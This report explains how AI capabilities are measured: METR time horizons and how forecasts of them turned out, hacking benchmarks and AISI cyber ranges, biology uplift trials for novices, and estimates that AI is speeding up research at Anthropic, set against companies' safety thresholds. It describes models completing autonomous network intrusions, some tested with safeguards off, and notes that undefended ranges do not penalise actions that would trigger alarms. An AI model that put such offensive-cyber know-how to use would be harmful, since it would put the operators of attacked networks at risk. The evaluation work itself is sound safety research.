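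Truong and colleagues also estimated models' abilities from easy questions alone and predicted how scores on harder questions would rise with compute. The predictions were close to the real scores, even when the easy and hard questions came from separate benchmarks, the easier and harder versions of a set of science questions called ARC (unrelated to Chollet's puzzles). Forecasters want to make this kind of prediction, but the difficulties of the harder questions came from other models' answers, so the method can't estimate the difficulty of a question that no model has attempted. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to established benchmarks.

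The method also failed to find a useful trend on three of the ten benchmarks, including WinoGrande. Nearly all the questions in those benchmarks had similar difficulty and discrimination, so each answer revealed little about a model's ability.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

METR's original trend was too slow. The first version of its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, came out in March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour. Doubling every seven months from there gives about 7 hours in November 2026, but METR measured 27. The trend wouldn't reach 27 hours until around the end of 2027. The paper also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. That estimate came from only six systems, but a four-month doubling time gives 32 hours for November 2026, which is much closer to the measured value. Both comparisons are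 approximate because the tasks changed.

METR's January 2026 limitations note still defended the original extrapolation, which predicted a one-month horizon (167 hours) in about 2030. The horizon would now reach 167 hours before January 2030 unless growth slowed to one doubling every 14 months.

Some faster forecasts also failed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in August 2025 that horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt had earlier seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by that month, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, included a faster-than-exponential curve with an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that GPT-5's 80% horizon was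 25 minutes. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the 80% horizon to only a little over an hour.

*METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown, but it had not appeared by November 2026, when the doubling time was still about 3.6 months. The forecast could still be right, because the post allowed for a slowdown as late as 2027.

On 14 January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast what it would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra allowed for faster recent growth and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Weeks later, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it.

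METR's November estimate of 27 hours was close to Cotra's January median and far below the March guess. METR's newer, harder tasks may explain some of the gap from the March guess, since Cotra was forecasting for tasks like those in the older set, on which the same models might have scored higher. Cotra had not taken the 12-hour estimate literally. The March revision was based on Opus 4.6 solving most of the software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and on AI agents having written a web browser and a C compiler. But those two projects had unusually precise specifications, so they may have been a poor guide to performance on METR's less precisely specified tasks.

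The AI Futures Project's more elaborate model, by contrast, underestimated how much AI would speed up AI progress. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that the speedup would be a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then concluded from a METR report on Anthropic that the factor had reached about 1.7. They brought their forecasts for AI that can replace a company's human researchers forward to 2027. Their simpler extrapolations, which used trends such as the share of research tasks that AI automates at Anthropic, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

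## Difficulty measures for cyberattack, biology and AI research

Time horizons mostly describe ordinary software work, but AI companies' safety policies focus on more specific dangers, mainly AI that can break into computer systems, help people make biological weapons or speed up AI research. Hacking tasks often come with recorded human times, but laboratory work seldom does, and AI research tasks often have no clear endpoint for timing people. Evaluators have therefore turned to other measures for laboratory work and AI research.

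### First-solve times in hacking contests

Security specialists practise in capture-the-flag contests, where teams search a deliberately flawed system for a weakness they can use to retrieve a secret string, the flag. A submitted flag is either right or wrong, so a computer can mark it. *Cybench* (2024) turned 40 challenges from four such contests into a benchmark for AI systems. They range from toy puzzles to close simulations of professional hacking. The benchmark also divides the challenges into subtasks, so evaluators can see how far an AI system got before it failed.

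Cybench rates each challenge by its first-solve time, the time the fastest team took in the original contest. Liu and colleagues, who used Cybench to test *BRIDGE*'s predictions of human time, report first-solve times from under five minutes to over 24 hours. First-solve time predicted AI performance well at first. In 2024, AI systems attempting whole challenges without subtasks solved none with a first-solve time above 11 minutes.

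Contest times cost evaluators nothing, and the teams were trying to win, unlike a baseliner who gives up because the pay is too low. But the fastest team's time can be far shorter than a typical expert's, and it tends to fall as more teams enter, so the same challenge looks easier in a more popular contest. Suppose teams differ as much as METR's baseliners, 80% of whose times fall within a factor of three of a task's true time. If a challenge takes a typical team eight hours, the fastest of ten teams will probably need about 2.2 hours, and the fastest of 100 about one hour.

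Other features of contests distort the recorded times. The clock usually starts when the organisers release a challenge, so a first-solve time of 24 hours may be too long because it includes sleep and work on other challenges. The recorded time may be too short if several members of a team work on one challenge together, because an hour on the clock then represents more than an hour of work. Nobody can correct for both effects without knowing what each team was doing.

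Cybench's difficulty labels also match AI performance less closely than they once did. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gave AI models ten attempts at each of the 40 challenges and counted one success as a pass. Llama 4 Maverick passed seven. The report warns that the labels do not always reflect how well the models perform. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, Claude Mythos then became the first model to complete all the challenges, so Cybench can no longer separate the strongest systems.

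### Cyber time horizons

In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), Sean Peters applied METR's method to hacking. Peters combined five collections of tasks, from terminal commands that take a few seconds to Cybench's 40 challenges. The best systems of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and horizons had doubled about every five months. On METR's software tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes.

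Part of that gap may come from errors in the human times. Peters used first-solve times for Cybench and relied partly on estimates for other tasks. If first-solve times are an eighth of a typical expert's time, every Cybench challenge is three doublings too low on the difficulty scale. The short tasks don't have this problem, so the error would understate the strongest systems' horizons most and make progress look slower than it was.

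The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has a larger programme, described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In each of its self-contained tasks, a system must find and exploit a weakness. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It reports 80% horizons and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions.

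In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

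AISI's tasks were by then too easy to settle the question. Only six take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time within the token limit. But a system with a true success rate of 80% on such tasks would pass six randomly chosen ones 26% of the time, so even a perfect record is not enough to tell whether a system's 80% horizon is 12 hours or far longer.

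Without the token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But the limit makes the horizon depend partly on how efficiently a model uses tokens. If a new model solves the same tasks as the old one with half the tokens, it will finish more of them within the limit and its horizon will rise. A determined attacker could pay for more than 2.5 million tokens, so the limited horizon understates what the attacker could get from the model.

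AISI also grades tasks by the experience a person would need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models completed apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time on average in 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The technology news site DIGIT reports that 2025 was also the first time a model completed an expert-level task, which can require up to ten years of experience. Unlike an expert's completion time, the experience required shows when a task that takes an expert only an hour is one a beginner could not do in a month.

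### From contest challenges to defended networks

A contest challenge contains a known security flaw and has no defenders. In his 2025 talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI explained that the institute moved away from such challenges because they lack realism, have limited complexity and represent defensive monitoring poorly. AISI has therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with many connected machines.

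AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, starting after the attacker has got in. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The same version of Mythos Preview completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI cautioned that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize models for actions that would set off alarms.

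That omission can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose both always finish an undefended range, but one makes two noticeable mistakes and the other makes 20. If defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each mistake and expelling the intruder, the first system still succeeds 81% of the time and the second only 12%. Human time can't predict this difference, because a short task may involve more visible mistakes than a long one. To estimate success against a defended network, evaluators would need to record how often a system does something defenders could notice.

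AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route to success. Both models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

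This is much better evidence about real networks than a contest score, because the models had to find weaknesses that the designers had not put there. But it did not test the models against a defended network. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards off.

A single range also makes a poor scale. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0% and the two newer models scored 100%, so we know only that the range's difficulty lies between their abilities. Without a planted route, the designers also have no intended solution whose steps they can count or time. They would have to pay experts to attack the range, and each might take a different way in.

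### Why hours fit laboratory work poorly

A technician testing a soil sample for a harmless bacterium might spend 20 minutes preparing dishes, then wait two days for the bacteria to grow. The human time could be counted as 20 minutes or two days, but neither figure measures how hard the test is. A beginner might spend the same 20 minutes, contaminate the dishes without noticing, and find out two days later.

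Much of the difficulty in biology is tacit skill, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Skill mostly changes whether a procedure works, and may hardly change how long it takes. Waiting makes a task longer without requiring more skill, as when a slower strain needs four days to grow and the task takes twice as long. A delivery that takes a month also adds calendar time, and a material that nobody will supply can stop the work altogether, however skilled the person is.

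METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes lowers the chance of success by a similar amount. There is little reason to expect this when most of that time is spent waiting. Biology evaluators instead compare AI systems with experts on the same questions, or compare beginners who have AI help with beginners who don't.

### Virologists, novices and AI help

The best-known comparison with experts is the *Virology Capabilities Test*, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. It has 322 questions about problems in practical virology work, many of them with images. To get a question right, a solver must mark all the correct statements in a list and no others. With five statements there are 32 ways to mark the list, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

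Virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1% of questions in their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, about one unit of log-odds higher, and outscored 94% of the experts on the questions each had received. Comparing scores with those of experts shows how rare a given level of knowledge is among specialists, which a percentage alone can't show. But someone who can choose the right explanation for a failed experiment may not be able to carry out a successful one.

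DIGIT reports AISI's finding that AI systems were already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. The research group Active Site tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, it assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone for five practical tasks that together modelled a virology workflow.

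Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial therefore found no benefit on its main outcome, but so few people succeeded that it would probably not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate. Individual tasks were more informative. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it. AI help made this task 0.6 units easier on Rasch's scale, though the difference could still be chance (P = 0.059). When the tasks were pooled, the success rate was about 1.4 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

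Novices benefited much more when the tasks were on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert results. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

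The contrast between 4.16 and 1.4 fits the idea that practical skill limits novices more than information does. But the two figures come from different tasks and people, and the interval for the laboratory result is wide. Such a trial also takes months. Active Site tested models from mid-2025 and published its results in 2026, when much stronger models were available, and repeating the trial on newer models would cost more than rerunning a benchmark.

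### AI research at equal budgets

RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin and colleagues at METR introduced in 2024, compares what people and AI systems achieve in the same amount of time. Each task starts from a working solution, which scores 0, and has a strong reference solution, which scores 1. A solution halfway between them scores about 0.5, and one better than the reference scores above 1.

METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. It let AI agents divide their time among several attempts and keep the best, so eight hours could mean sixteen half-hour attempts. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high.

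Whether people or AI systems did better therefore depended on how much time they had. The 2024 agents, built on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, improved quickly at first and then only a little, while people kept improving. Comparing them only at two hours would have suggested that AI research was nearly automated. These results are now dated, but METR's later spending curves apply the same idea to money.

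A fair comparison can also give people and AI systems equal computing power instead of equal time. An AI agent can write code many times faster than a person, but both have to wait for the same computers to train a model. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn published *TasteVal*, which compares people and AI systems by how much they achieve with the same computing power. The solver designs the experiments and draws conclusions from the results, but a fixed coding agent runs the experiments, so programming faster gives a solver no advantage.

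On eight open-ended research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, meaning it could get a similar result with about 43% of the compute. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, models would have matched the best experts three or four months before Opus 5.5.

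*TasteVal* measures how well a solver chooses experiments after someone has set the problem. Choosing a worthwhile problem may be harder for AI systems. Kinniment and colleagues had AI systems design evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, which suggests this. *TasteVal* also has only eight tasks, and a company's own research problems may differ from all of them.

### Progress at Anthropic

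Researchers can also measure whether a company's models are improving faster than before, instead of assessing individual research tasks. METR studied Anthropic this way from August to October 2026, using staff interviews and internal data. The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

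The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

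Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

The index's zero point and the size of its units cancel out of the ratio, but the ratio still depends on the units being equal all along the scale, which Lewis doubts. If a change in the benchmarks made each point 1.4 times as easy to gain at the top of the scale, a true acceleration of 1.4 would look like one of 1.9. This is a real possibility. METR says that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and the unofficial reference page *Epoch AI* says that most of them are internal and only sparsely linked to the public data. Outsiders therefore can't check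 the index by comparing it with Epoch AI's.

Even a perfect index would show only that progress had sped up, not why. METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If so, AI accounts for 0.7 of the extra 0.9, meaning it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it calls the 80% very uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

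The public largely has to take METR's word for these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted evidence may strengthen METR's case but would not necessarily settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

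Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the historical rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate is more cautious than the index alone would suggest, and it covers only the kind of work that benchmarks measure well.

### What safety thresholds ask for

Safety thresholds seldom use any of these units. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the "High" level of cyber capability by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A contest score is weak evidence of that ability. Zero Energy comes much closer to testing it, but someone still has to decide whether a network with strong controls and no security team counts as reasonably hardened, and a 12-hour horizon on contest-style tasks doesn't settle that.

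For biology, OpenAI's threshold is meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Trials with novices are the right kind of test because they measure the difference that AI makes to people. They don't establish how large a difference is meaningful, and a 1.4-fold increase with an interval that includes no effect could be used to argue that the threshold has been met or that it hasn't. Active Site's trial also didn't use the threshold's baseline, because its comparison group had the internet of 2025.

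Thresholds for AI research are more numerical. One test for OpenAI's "Critical" level is whether AI lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the test was whether AI could fit two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. A capability index can help measure such speedups, but both companies' wording also requires a judgement about whether AI caused them.

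Whether Anthropic's pace of progress has more than doubled can depend on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with a period that began in March 2024, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on the public index sped up by 90% in April 2024. If both accelerations were real and the two indexes were comparable, Anthropic's recent pace would be about 3.6 times the pace before April 2024, well above double. However, the evidence for the 2024 speed-up is weak, and AI may have had little to do with it.

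Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but so far by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two. According to the private report, that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

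No current measure can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so whoever interprets the evidence decides whether a threshold of exactly two has been crossed. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, goes further and thinks Anthropic has passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".
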